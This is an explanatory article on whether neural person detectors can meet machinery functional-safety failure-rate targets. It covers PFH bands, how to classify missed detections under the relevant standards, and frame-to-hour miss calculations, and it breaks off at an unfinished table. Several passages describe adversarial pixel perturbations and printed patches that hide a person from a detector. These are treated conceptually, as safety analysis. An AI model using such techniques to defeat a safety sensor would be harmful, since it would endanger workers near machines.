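# Adversarial examples and dangerous-failure rates in the functional safety of neural person detection

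## What a failure-rate target measures and what an adversarial example shows

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. For example, a sensor that stops a robot when someone approaches protects that person only while the sensor, the logic behind it and the switches on the motors all work, whereas a fence needs no electronics. Engineers assume that one of these parts will eventually fail, so standards for such equipment limit how often, per hour of operation, the protection may fail in a way that leaves people exposed.

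Adversarial examples come from a different field, machine learning, where researchers have studied them since about 2014. A neural network may classify a photograph correctly, then misclassify it after someone changes the pixels slightly in a direction calculated to cause the error. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

When a safety system uses a neural network for sensing, a safety engineer needs to know how many dangerous failures to expect per hour. Researchers can often construct an image of a person that the network fails to recognise. It is not obvious how much the engineer can learn about the failure rate from such an image, and researchers have interpreted these findings quite differently.

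### A camera that stops a robot arm

For example, a robot arm might work at a bench in a cell with one open side. A camera points down at the floor in front of it, and a neural network checks each image for people. When the network reports a person inside a marked zone, a safety controller cuts power to the arm, which stays still until someone presses a reset button.

The safety function here is to stop the arm when a person enters the zone. It counts as a safety function because its failure can immediately raise the risk to someone. Engineers write such functions as requirements. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) requires a walking robot to come to a safe standstill when someone crosses the open side of its cell or presses the emergency stop, and to stay still until an operator acknowledges the stop. The sensor is a light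 curtain, a row of beams that reacts to anything that interrupts it, without needing to recognise what it is. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the paper leaves the scanner out of its safety argument because nobody had established how reliable or independent it was.

Some designs do rely on recognition. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes orchard machines whose pedestrian detectors, some of them neural, process camera and lidar data and send the results to a safety controller. The controller has one of the highest ratings that machinery standards offer, but that rating does not cover the neural detectors.

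IEC 61508, the standard on which most functional safety standards are based, defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function. Iddir (2015), in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, summarises how the standard divides failures into dangerous and safe. A dangerous failure could put the safety system in a dangerous state or leave it unable to do its job, while a safe failure could not. In the robot cell, a network that reports a person on an empty floor stops production unnecessarily, which is a safe failure. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty floor, the arm will keep moving when somebody walks in, which is a dangerous failure. A network that overlooks the person leads to the same outcome, although nothing has broken. The standards treat random breakdowns differently from flaws that recur whenever the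 same conditions recur.

### Dangerous failures per hour

Two standards govern the control systems of machines. The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), and the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 62061, whose current edition is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2024). They use different methods but aim for the same reduction in risk. Both describe a safety function's failures with one quantity, PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Older texts write PFHD and call it a probability per hour, but the difference hardly matters at values this small.

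ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, and IEC 62061 has three safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 3. Each level covers a band of PFH, so the limit is not the same for all machines. The table takes the PL bands from *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, and the SIL bands from Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*. The last column converts each band into years of uninterrupted running, at 8,760 hours a year.

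| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | SIL | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The level a machine needs depends on three judgements: how severe the injury would be, how often or for how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues explain these with a decision tree called the risk graph. Exposure normally counts as frequent when people reach into the danger area more than once every 15 minutes. A paper-cutting guillotine needs PL e because its injuries are irreversible, exposure is constant and the blade is too fast to avoid. If the robot arm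 can cause serious injury and people come close to it all day, but it moves slowly enough for an alert person to step back, it needs PL d.

PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which for a single arm running day and night means one in 114 years at most. That sounds like never. But the figure is an average over hours of operation, wherever they accumulate, and a manufacturer with 1,000 such arms in continuous use collects a million hours in about six weeks. At the very edge of PL d, then, one arm somewhere in that fleet would lose its protection every six weeks or so. (Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is standing there at the time.)

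Conventional components use little of this allowance. Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the detection part has a PFH of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the evaluation part 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together they use less than one per cent of the PL d limit. If a network's misses count against the same limit, they will determine whether the robot cell meets it.

A good PFH is not enough on its own for a PL or a SIL. ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems into categories by their structure, and in the two highest a single fault must not disable the safety function. It also sets requirements for diagnostics (the share of dangerous faults that the system itself detects), protection against causes that disable two channels at once, software development and avoiding design errors. Hauke and colleagues write that even the most favourable failure probability is of no benefit if the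 designers have overlooked something fundamental. IEC 62061 has a comparable rule. According to the page *IEC 62061* by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, a part in which 60 to 90 per cent of failures are safe or detected can reach at most SIL 1 if a single fault can disable it, and at most SIL 2 if it can survive one fault.

Carrone goes further for software and argues that nobody can demonstrate by measurement that a software-based system meets the per-hour figures. In practice, he says, the level therefore sets how rigorously a team must specify, check and document its work. This matters for neural networks because their behaviour comes from training data and no one specifies it line by line. The standards have only begun to deal with neural networks. A draft of the third edition of the definitions in IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic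 safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence.

### Errors, and the inputs a camera meets

One way to compare a failure rate with an adversarial example is to picture every possible image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, calculate that an image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels can take more than 10 to the power 6,000,000 different values. Most of these would look like static, but even a very conservative count of the pictures a camera could actually take is 10⁴⁰⁰.

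*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines the error set as all the points at which the network gives the wrong answer. In the robot cell, this set contains every image of a person that the network reports as empty floor, including images that no camera will ever take. It also contains false alarms, which are not dangerous failures.

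The operating distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, is the collection of inputs the network will receive in use, each with its frequency. In the robot cell, workers in grey overalls under the hall lights make up nearly all of it, and a visitor in a carnival costume appears once a decade if at all.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. For example, a network may correctly detect a worker at the edge of the zone, but detect no one after someone shifts each pixel in the image by one or two brightness levels out of 256. The worker is still plainly visible, and Ford and colleagues' definitions assume that the correct answer is the same for the altered image as for the original. They also use the term for any input close to a clean image that the network gets wrong, however that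 input was produced.

Changing pixels in this way requires access to the data between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch does not require this access. It is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector err when the pattern is in the camera's view. A worker could walk into the zone wearing a shirt with such a print, and the arm would keep moving. Physical versions are possible because adversarial examples can still work when captured by a camera, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes in a survey of the field.

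### Rate and existence

The rate depends on the error set and the operating distribution together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the probability that a network gets its next input wrong as an integral, which for a finite number of possible images becomes a sum:

λ = Σ p(x) · I(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if x lies in the error set and 0 otherwise. Each error counts in proportion to how often its input occurs, so an error on an image that never occurs adds nothing. For the robot cell, the sum should include only missed people. Zhao and colleagues similarly separate reading a red traffic light as green, which is critical to safety, from reading green as red, which only affects performance. The result is a probability per image, and converting it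 to a rate per hour takes further steps.

Worst-case robustness is the property that no allowed perturbation of an input causes an error. A single point of the error set within a distance ε of an image x is enough to violate it. Ford and colleagues measure this property for a whole network as the share of ordinary images whose nearest error is farther away than ε. That share depends on how often each image x occurs, but not on how often the nearby error occurs, which can be never.

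A simplified example illustrates how much what a failure-rate target measures can differ from what an adversarial example shows. Suppose a single number between 0 and 10, such as the scene's brightness, fully described each image of a person, and all values were equally common.

Detector A misses every person at a brightness above 9.9, when the sun shines straight into the lens, and so fails on 1 per cent of its inputs. It still looks excellent by the worst-case test, because the nearest error to an ordinary scene at brightness 5 is 4.9 away, and 98.9 per cent of all inputs have no error within a distance of 0.01.

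Detector B handles glare, but it makes errors in 1,000 intervals spaced evenly along the scale, one every 0.01, each 10⁻¹² wide. Every input has an error within 0.005 of it, so B fails the worst-case test everywhere. B's error rate is one ten-billionth, the fraction of the scale that the intervals cover.

If ten people an hour walk up to the arm and one image decides each time, A misses someone every ten hours on average, far worse than PL a. B misses someone once in a billion hours, better than the PL e band. But if a saboteur can shift the brightness by 0.005 at will, B misses everyone, while A's miss rate barely rises. The nearest error can therefore be very close even when errors are very rare, or distant even when they are frequent, and neither the distance nor the failure rate can be calculated from the other without knowing more about the shape of the error set.

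Ordinary software can also contain errors that users rarely encounter. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) cite an old finding that about a third of the bugs in some conventional programs would each take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. They argue that hunting for those bugs wastes a testing budget. That is reasonable for any one such bug, but the failure rates add up. A bug that occurs once in 5,000 years contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which on its own would be within the range for PL e. A thousand such bugs contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which puts the system at PL a.

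For the robot cell, the target is PL d, which means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour under the operating distribution. Someone then presents an adversarial example, a point in the error set close to an ordinary image of a person in the zone. What does its existence imply about the dangerous-failure rate, or about how far to trust a measurement of that rate?

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon, and that the errors close to an image are about what one would expect from the network's error rate in noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that a network can withstand large random disturbances and still fail under a tiny crafted one, so good results on random samples can hide the weakness.

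## What kind of failure a missed person is

A test team can find a missed person by random sampling or by crafting an image, but neither result affects the robot cell's PFH until someone decides whether misses count toward it. IEC 61508 and the standards based on it treat a failure according to its cause. Engineers calculate a failure rate for parts that wear out, and follow prescribed methods to keep mistakes out of the design. A neural network that misses someone has not worn out, and it may be exactly the network its designers meant to build, so it is not obvious which treatment applies.

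Suppose a worker kneels in front of the robot arm to pick up a bolt. The camera is clean and in focus, the computer works correctly and the software does what its programmers intended. The network detects no one, and the arm keeps moving. Someone later runs the stored image through the network again and gets the same result.

An engineer could call a missed kneeling worker a random failure, because nobody knew when a worker would kneel that way. It also looks like a systematic failure, because the detector misses the worker every time it receives the same image. A third possibility is a performance insufficiency, a limit of the intended function that causes harm although nothing is broken. The classification determines what evidence the manufacturer must produce.

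### When something really is broken

The network could have missed the same worker for more ordinary reasons. A memory fault might have altered one of its stored weights, or a programmer's mistake might have cut off the bottom third of every image. The worker would be in the same danger, but engineers would agree that the memory fault is a random hardware failure and the cropping mistake is a systematic one.

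Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, leaves both of these to IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262. He traces the chain by which errors in the trained network itself lead to failure. In the robot cell, the training data might contain too few pictures of people close to the floor. This leaves the network with a weakness that has no effect until an input such as the kneeling worker triggers it and the network gives a wrong output. That output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not correct it, for instance by ruling out that a person who was standing in the middle of the floor a moment ago has vanished.

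ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, similarly separates the model, which holds what the system has learned, from the algorithm that applies the model to an input. Existing functional safety methods can often handle the algorithm because it resembles ordinary software, but they are harder to apply to a learned model that is too complex for anyone to understand and verify.

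### The kneeling worker under three definitions

A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded, such as when a solder joint cracks or a relay contact welds shut. Manufacturers can run many copies of a part, count how many fail and assign a failure rate. By this definition, the miss is not a random hardware failure, because nothing had degraded when the worker knelt down. A brand-new camera and computer running the same network would have missed the worker in the same image.

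IEC 61508-4 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Missing the kneeling worker seems to fit this definition, since the same image always produces the same miss and no repair will help.

Practitioners on the System Safety mailing list argued about this in December 2019. Bruce Hunter wrote that machine learning failures have deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data, but he thought it too early to dismiss them as just systematic failures. He said the answer depends partly on whether the network stops learning once its designers have validated it, because a network that keeps learning can acquire new faults. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, doubted that the failures were deterministic.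 Networks perform trillions of calculations on rounded numbers, and he did not think anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

Ladkin's doubt seems to apply to fewer cases than it first appears. Some processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the last digits of the result. That could reverse the network's output for an image on the edge of the error set, but not for one well inside it. An effect that nobody can predict may still be repeatable. Hunter's description holds for most misses by a network with fixed weights, such as the one in the robot cell.

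The second half of the definition causes more trouble. A programmer who finds the cropping mistake can correct one line and explain why the fault has gone, but a team that finds the network missing a kneeling worker will probably add pictures of kneeling people and retrain it. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that it is quite hard to find the root cause of a wrong output, and that nobody can analyse the effects of retraining in fine detail. The team therefore has to validate the whole system again after each retraining, because the new network may detect the kneeling worker but miss somebody the old one detected.

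The third definition comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards "caused by functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in what the designers specified or limits in how well the equipment performs. ISO (2022) lists example causes, including a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in the sensor input, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. This definition fits the case of the kneeling worker well.

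ISO concedes that one could also interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps them apart because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for ways in which the equipment might depart from it. That approach will find the cropping mistake, but it has little to offer when the equipment does exactly what its designers built it to do and the result is still dangerous. (ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so the builder of a robot cell can borrow its reasoning but cannot claim to conform to it.)

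### Whether the network broke a specification

One argument for calling the miss an insufficiency is that the network violated no written specification. In ordinary software, a specification lists what the program must do for each kind of input, and a bug is a departure from that list. Nobody can write such a list for pictures of people. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. If the training set contained no kneeling workers, a network that misses one has not departed from its specification.

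But the robot cell does have a written requirement to stop the arm when a person enters the zone, and the arm did not stop. The missed detection violated the safety function's specification as plainly as a faulty relay would. The gap in the specification is between that requirement and the network, and designers can narrow it. Burton says that a requirement such as detecting a pedestrian in the road is superficial until someone has defined what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate.

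So the label depends to some extent on how much the designers wrote down, even when the image, the network and the danger are the same. If their requirements include adults in any posture within four metres of the arm, a design that misses the kneeling worker fails to meet them, and the failure looks systematic. If the requirements mention only people who are standing or walking, the network has met them and the specification was insufficient.

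### Fixed errors that arrive at random

An older argument treats errors of this sort as if they were random, without assuming that anything wears out. The error set is fixed once training ends, but the inputs vary unpredictably, because nobody knows which worker will next walk up to the arm, in what clothes and under what light. Occasionally an input falls in the error set. Someone who watches only the arm will see misses at irregular intervals, and can count them and divide by the hours of operation, as with relays.

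Engineers have long disagreed about applying this reasoning to conventional software. Some accept that a program has a failure rate in a given use, while others hold that a program is either correct or not and that only hardware fails at a rate. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported to the System Safety list that the committees writing guidance on machine learning in aircraft were split in the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had accepted failure modes and failure rates as valid concepts for machine learning models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

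Burton favors using failure rates. He expects that assuring the safety of machine learning, unlike that of traditional software, will require statistical arguments about how often the system still fails. He considers a system acceptably safe if it meets its guarantees with at least a minimum probability over the distribution of inputs it encounters in operation. A team can only estimate this probability from a sample of tests, and he warns that the estimate will always be approximate because nobody fully knows the true distribution.

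The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the resulting rate depends on the surroundings as well as the network. A relay's failure rate stays about the same from one factory to another, with some allowance for heat and vibration. A detector that misses one person in 100,000 in a tidy hall could miss one in 100 where everyone wears reflective clothing. The rate is also valid only if inputs arrive independently of the network's weaknesses, which is not true if someone is choosing the inputs.

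### What a published PFH counts

A PFH calculation covers mainly random hardware failures. The engineer takes the failure rates of the components, adjusts for redundancy and for faults that the diagnostics catch, and calculates a figure for the whole chain. Systematic failures are addressed only through requirements on how rigorously a team works, and the PFH includes no term for the bugs that remain.

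The label matters because the PFH excludes a neural detector's misses if the manufacturer treats them as systematic failures or as performance insufficiencies, which belong to a separate analysis. A camera could have a PFH of 10⁻⁷, which is good enough for PL d, while its network misses one person every day. The network would then fail dangerously at about 400,000 times the published rate, although that rate would still be correct for the electronics.

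Sonair's ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor, has a stated PFH below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is at most 15 per cent of the PL d allowance. Sick's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, is rated PL c. Both respond to objects at a measured distance, so they do not have to recognise an object as a person. They can still miss people, for example if clothing reflects too little sound or light.

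Invanta's AI camera, which reached SIL 1 in 2025, is closer to the detector in the robot cell. The SIL 1 rating alone does not show whether the assessment covered only the electronics and the software that runs the network, or also how reliably the trained network finds people. None of these ratings is a miss rate. A buyer who wants a miss rate needs the scope of the certificate and the results of the detection tests, including who the test subjects were, their postures and clothing, the lighting, and how many people the camera missed.

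In cars, the two kinds of analysis can give very different results for the same hazard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception system might wrongly judge a road suitable and switch the function on. Their functional safety analysis under ISO 26262 gave this hazard the lowest rating, quality management only, because the driver remains responsible for the car. An analysis under ISO 21448 showed that the same event could cause severe injuries, and traced it to a possible flaw in what the network had learned. That standard would then require the developers to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues complain that many engineers stop after the first analysis.

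### Counting wrong outputs as component failures

Morikawa and Matsubara propose to bring misses back into the functional safety calculation. They first observe that a network can give wrong outputs even if its developers have followed a reliable process perfectly. They also believe that current standards do not allow a safety requirement to include an explicit probability of not meeting it. This is a problem for neural detectors, which certainly have some probability of failure.

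One of their solutions is to install three or more different networks and treat a wrong output from any of them as a component failure, rather than as the performance limitation it would be under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 requires no further measures against combinations of three or more independent hardware faults because they are so unlikely. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous misses by the networks could qualify for the same exemption if the networks err independently. They acknowledge that hardware has very low failure rates and that nobody has shown that networks can match them. The proposal also depends entirely on independence, and different networks may well fail on the same inputs.

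Another of their solutions measures the dangerous failure rate directly. It uses a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people, to convert a permitted PFH into a required probability of a safe output. In their rough comparison of five approaches by cost and difficulty, it ties for the best score with relying on a long record of trouble-free use, though they note a lack of experience with this approach. An advantage for the robot cell is that failing to detect the kneeling worker would then count against the PL d limit.

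A more cautious option is to keep the network out of the safety function. Morikawa and Matsubara describe an independent monitor that detects dangerous situations and carries the safety rating in place of the network. Similarly, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, many systems are likely to need a layer of fixed rules to keep the AI within safe limits. The guide reports that practice under IEC 61508 is not to use AI components to implement safety functions directly. A monitor is hard to add to the robot cell because it would need some other way to detect a person the network misses, and if a light curtain can do that, the camera has no safety task left.

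### What the newer documents settle

TR 5469 was the first international document on functional safety and AI, and it is guidance only. It covers random hardware failures, the lack of a prior specification and adversarial inputs under separate headings. It sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing standards apply. A large neural network whose workings nobody can verify would not normally belong to Class I, where existing standards are enough.

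Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises the report on other grounds. He objects that the report relies on the terms "model" and "algorithm" without defining them in its list of terms, and that its picture of an algorithm consulting a model does not fit every safety-critical use of neural networks. His main example is a modified F-15 fighter in which a network adjusted the flight controls. The network was part of the controller, so its mistakes went straight to the control surfaces. The second objection is weaker for the robot cell, where a network interprets an image and conventional logic acts on the result.

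Ladkin's alternative is more useful here. For a model that answers questions, he says, engineers need to know which questions the system will put to it and whether they can argue that it answers them accurately. For a controller, he would require accuracy on all inputs within its operating limits. A single adversarial example within those limits disproves a claim of accuracy on all inputs, but it may have no bearing on the questions the system will actually put to a model. Ladkin also notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial, so a measured miss rate may not persuade an assessor, even from a large test.

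The car industry has made the clearest choice. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. The memory fault and the cropping mistake would count as malfunctions, and the kneeling worker as a functional insufficiency. The document does not set detailed limits, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project therefore needs its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new work items, shows that ISO proposed new documents in this series in February 2026, one for definitions and one for general requirements.

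Machinery has no such settled division yet. ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. They approved its development in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026. DIN's German project listing for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, but a draft at this stage is still open to technical changes.

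The disputed definitions of random and systematic failure come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. The AI terms in the draft third edition would not by themselves make misses count toward the PFH. A second edition of ISO 21448 is also an approved work item, according to ISO's French project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. Until a machinery standard assigns misses to a category, a detector's manufacturer and its assessor have to agree on one.

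### Where an adversarial miss belongs

A network may detect a standing worker correctly until a researcher slightly alters the pixels to create an adversarial example. Nothing has degraded, so this is not a random hardware failure either. But anyone who follows Morikawa and Matsubara in counting wrong outputs as component failures has to ask how often such a miss would happen. They would test the network on a large sample of people representative of the operating distribution and count the misses. The researcher's image adds nothing to that count, because the researcher searched for it instead of sampling it from that distribution.

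The same image carries much more weight if the miss is a systematic failure. A single repeatable example then demonstrates a flaw in the design, and how often it occurs does not matter at first. The manufacturer would have to show that it has a process for finding and removing such flaws. The National Academies recommend that teams test every learned component against adversarial attacks, and note that optimisation methods can generate these automatically. Documented tests, followed by retraining and a full new validation, would be the natural evidence.

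However, no known process removes these flaws completely. The National Academies report that the best networks on RobustBench, a standard benchmark, have not achieved much more than 70 per cent accuracy under attack. Methods that mathematically guarantee a network has no adversarial examples cover only narrow classes of change to the input and do not scale to large networks. If an assessor insisted that every known systematic fault be eliminated, no large image network would pass. An assessor who accepts some residual faults, as assessors of ordinary software do, needs a reason to think these ones are tolerable. The obvious reason is that they hardly ever occur, which again raises the question of how often they do.

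ISO 21448 comes closest to covering the adversarial miss, because it names a lack of robustness to sensor input variations as a cause of hazards. It is also harder to argue that the specification didn't cover this case than it was for the kneeling worker. The National Academies explain that safety with learned components depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. Missing a person in an image almost identical to a correctly detected one violates that assumption directly, whereas the assumption may not apply to a posture that was missing from the training data.

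To provide evidence under this heading, developers would identify the conditions that trigger the weakness, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, which can be a number of incidents per hour. Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists lack of robustness as one source of missed people. He proposes training on adversarial examples as a remedy and checking robustness by measuring how large a change the network can withstand. He would combine those measurements with a directly measured failure rate because he does not consider either sufficient alone.

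Intent can still take the case out of ISO 21448. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. If a worker's striped shirt happens to hide him from the detector, the shirt is a triggering condition that the safety team has to deal with. If he prints an optimised pattern on the shirt to walk past the camera unseen, this would count as abuse or an attack under the standard, even if the network receives the same pixels.

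For the deliberate case, the manufacturer would need to work out who could alter the image data or place a pattern in front of the camera, what they would gain, and which locks, checks or second sensors could stop them. A miss rate from ordinary operation is the wrong evidence for this. According to BSI, the scope of TS 22440 includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, so the future specification should at least require machine builders to consider both accidental and deliberate causes.

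## From missed frames to dangerous failures per hour

If the manufacturer of the robot cell and its assessor agree to count missed people toward the PFH, they need a figure in dangerous failures per hour. Tests of neural detectors usually produce a per-frame miss rate, the share of images containing a person in which the detector reports none. This rate has no unit of time. It also describes single images, whereas the robot cell fails dangerously only when someone reaches the moving arm.

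To convert a per-image miss rate into dangerous failures per hour, an engineer has to know how many images the network receives of each person while there is still time to stop, whether its misses in those images tend to occur together, and how often people approach. The arithmetic is simple, but a wrong assumption about the images can change the result by a factor of 100 million.

### Frames before it is too late to stop

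*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup very like the robot cell. At the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, ceiling cameras monitor a robot arm that must stop for people but not for the automated vehicles that carry goods past it. The specification assumes people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second.

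Suppose the marked zone in the robot cell starts 1.6 metres from the farthest point the arm can reach. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in one second. If the controller and brakes need half a second to stop the arm, the network has the other half-second to detect the worker, which is five frames at ten frames per second. Even if the sixth frame shows the worker clearly, the arm can't stop in time.

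If a detection in any one of the five frames stops the arm, the worker goes undetected only if the network misses them in all five. If misses are independent across frames, the probability of missing the worker throughout the approach is qⁿ, where q is the per-frame miss rate and n is the number of usable frames. For a network that misses people in 1 per cent of frames, this is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

Designers may not want a single frame to stop production. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 864,000 a day, so a network that raises a false alarm in one image out of 10,000 could stop the arm 86 times a day. A controller that waits for two detections among the five frames would avoid most of these stops, but it would also fail to stop the arm if the network missed the worker in four of the five frames. The probability of missing an approach then rises 500-fold, to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the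 controller waits for three detections, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁵.

Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, suggest that cars use a rule of this kind, accepting a pedestrian as real after detections in at least two of three frames. They calculate that voting raises a detector's score from 90.2 to 97.3 per cent. The calculation is correct for three independent frames, but they simply assume independence. Their starting score is also an average precision, which combines missed people and false alarms over many detector settings, so it is not the share of people the detector finds.

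### Approaches per hour

An approach is an event in which a person enters the zone and the safety function must act. The rate of dangerous failures is the number of approaches per hour multiplied by the probability of missing an approach. If ten people an hour approach the arm and the network misses each with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the rate is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is better than the PL e band.

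The sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1 uses the same relation in the other direction. Morikawa and Matsubara give it as

P > 1 − L / D

where P is the probability of a safe output when the function has to act, L is the upper limit on PFH, and D is the number of demands per hour. The permitted probability of a miss is therefore L divided by D. For the robot cell, L is 10⁻⁶ and D is 10, so the network may miss at most one approach in ten million. (This leaves the whole PL d allowance to the network, which is nearly right, since conventional stop circuits use less than one per cent of it.)

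In Morikawa and Matsubara's example, a network estimates the distance to an object, and P is the probability that the estimate falls within a safe range. A network that only reports whether someone is present estimates no distance, so P is the probability of detecting the person in time.

The specification also defines six performance classes by their permitted miss probability, and Morikawa and Matsubara match class E to SIL 3. They do not explain the probabilities, but each equals a familiar PFH limit divided by a round number of approaches. The last two columns of the table reconstruct the probabilities this way.

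| Performance class | Permitted probability of a miss | PFH limit that fits | Approaches that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ (PL a) | one a day |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | one an hour |
| C | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) | one an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ (PL d) | four an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ (PL e, SIL 3) | four an hour |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4 in IEC 61508) | four an hour |

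Four approaches an hour is one every 15 minutes, the point above which the risk graph normally counts exposure as frequent. If the reconstruction is right, a detector can exceed its class's failure limit on a machine that people approach more often than this. In the robot cell, which has ten approaches an hour, a detector that only just meets class D would fail 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which corresponds to PL c.

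IEC 61508 sets separate limits for functions in frequent use and functions that people rarely need, and Goldman and Tsotsos reproduce both sets. SIL 2 permits 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a frequently used function, but one failure in 100 uses for a rarely used one. A detector that misses 1 per cent of approaches seems to meet the second limit, which is easy to apply by mistake. One failure in 100 uses is about 10⁻⁶ per hour if the function is used once a year, but one failure every ten hours if it is used ten times an hour.

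The manufacturer also has to estimate the number of approaches, and it isn't obvious what to count. Someone who walks in while the arm is already standing still places no demand on the safety function, while a worker who leans in and out of the zone may place several in a minute. If the true number is twice the estimate, the true dangerous-failure rate is also twice the estimated rate.

### Misses that persist from frame to frame

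The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour assumes that the five frames are independent, which is hard to believe. They show the same worker in the same clothes and the same light within half a second. If a crate hides the worker's legs in the first frame, it probably still hides them in the fifth.

At the other extreme, the frames could be fully correlated, so that the network detects a person in either all five or none. The extra frames then don't reduce the miss rate, and the network misses 1 per cent of approaches. At ten approaches an hour, this gives 0.1 dangerous failures per hour, or one every ten hours. Both calculations use the same per-frame miss rate.

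The truth probably lies in between, because some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose each approach has its own per-frame miss rate q, which depends on the person's posture, clothing and surroundings, and that misses within an approach are independent once q is fixed. The overall probability of missing an approach is then the average of q⁵ over all approaches. This is higher than the fifth power of the average q, because a few approaches with a high q contribute almost all of the total.

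Suppose one person in 1,000 is hard to detect, perhaps because they are crouching, and the network misses them in 90 per cent of frames but misses everyone else in only 1 per cent. The probability of missing such a person in all five frames is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Missing these people alone causes 10 × 0.001 × 0.59, or about 6 × 10⁻³, dangerous failures per hour, which is roughly one a week.

| Assumption about the five frames | Probability of missing an approach | Dangerous failures per hour |
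|---|---|---|
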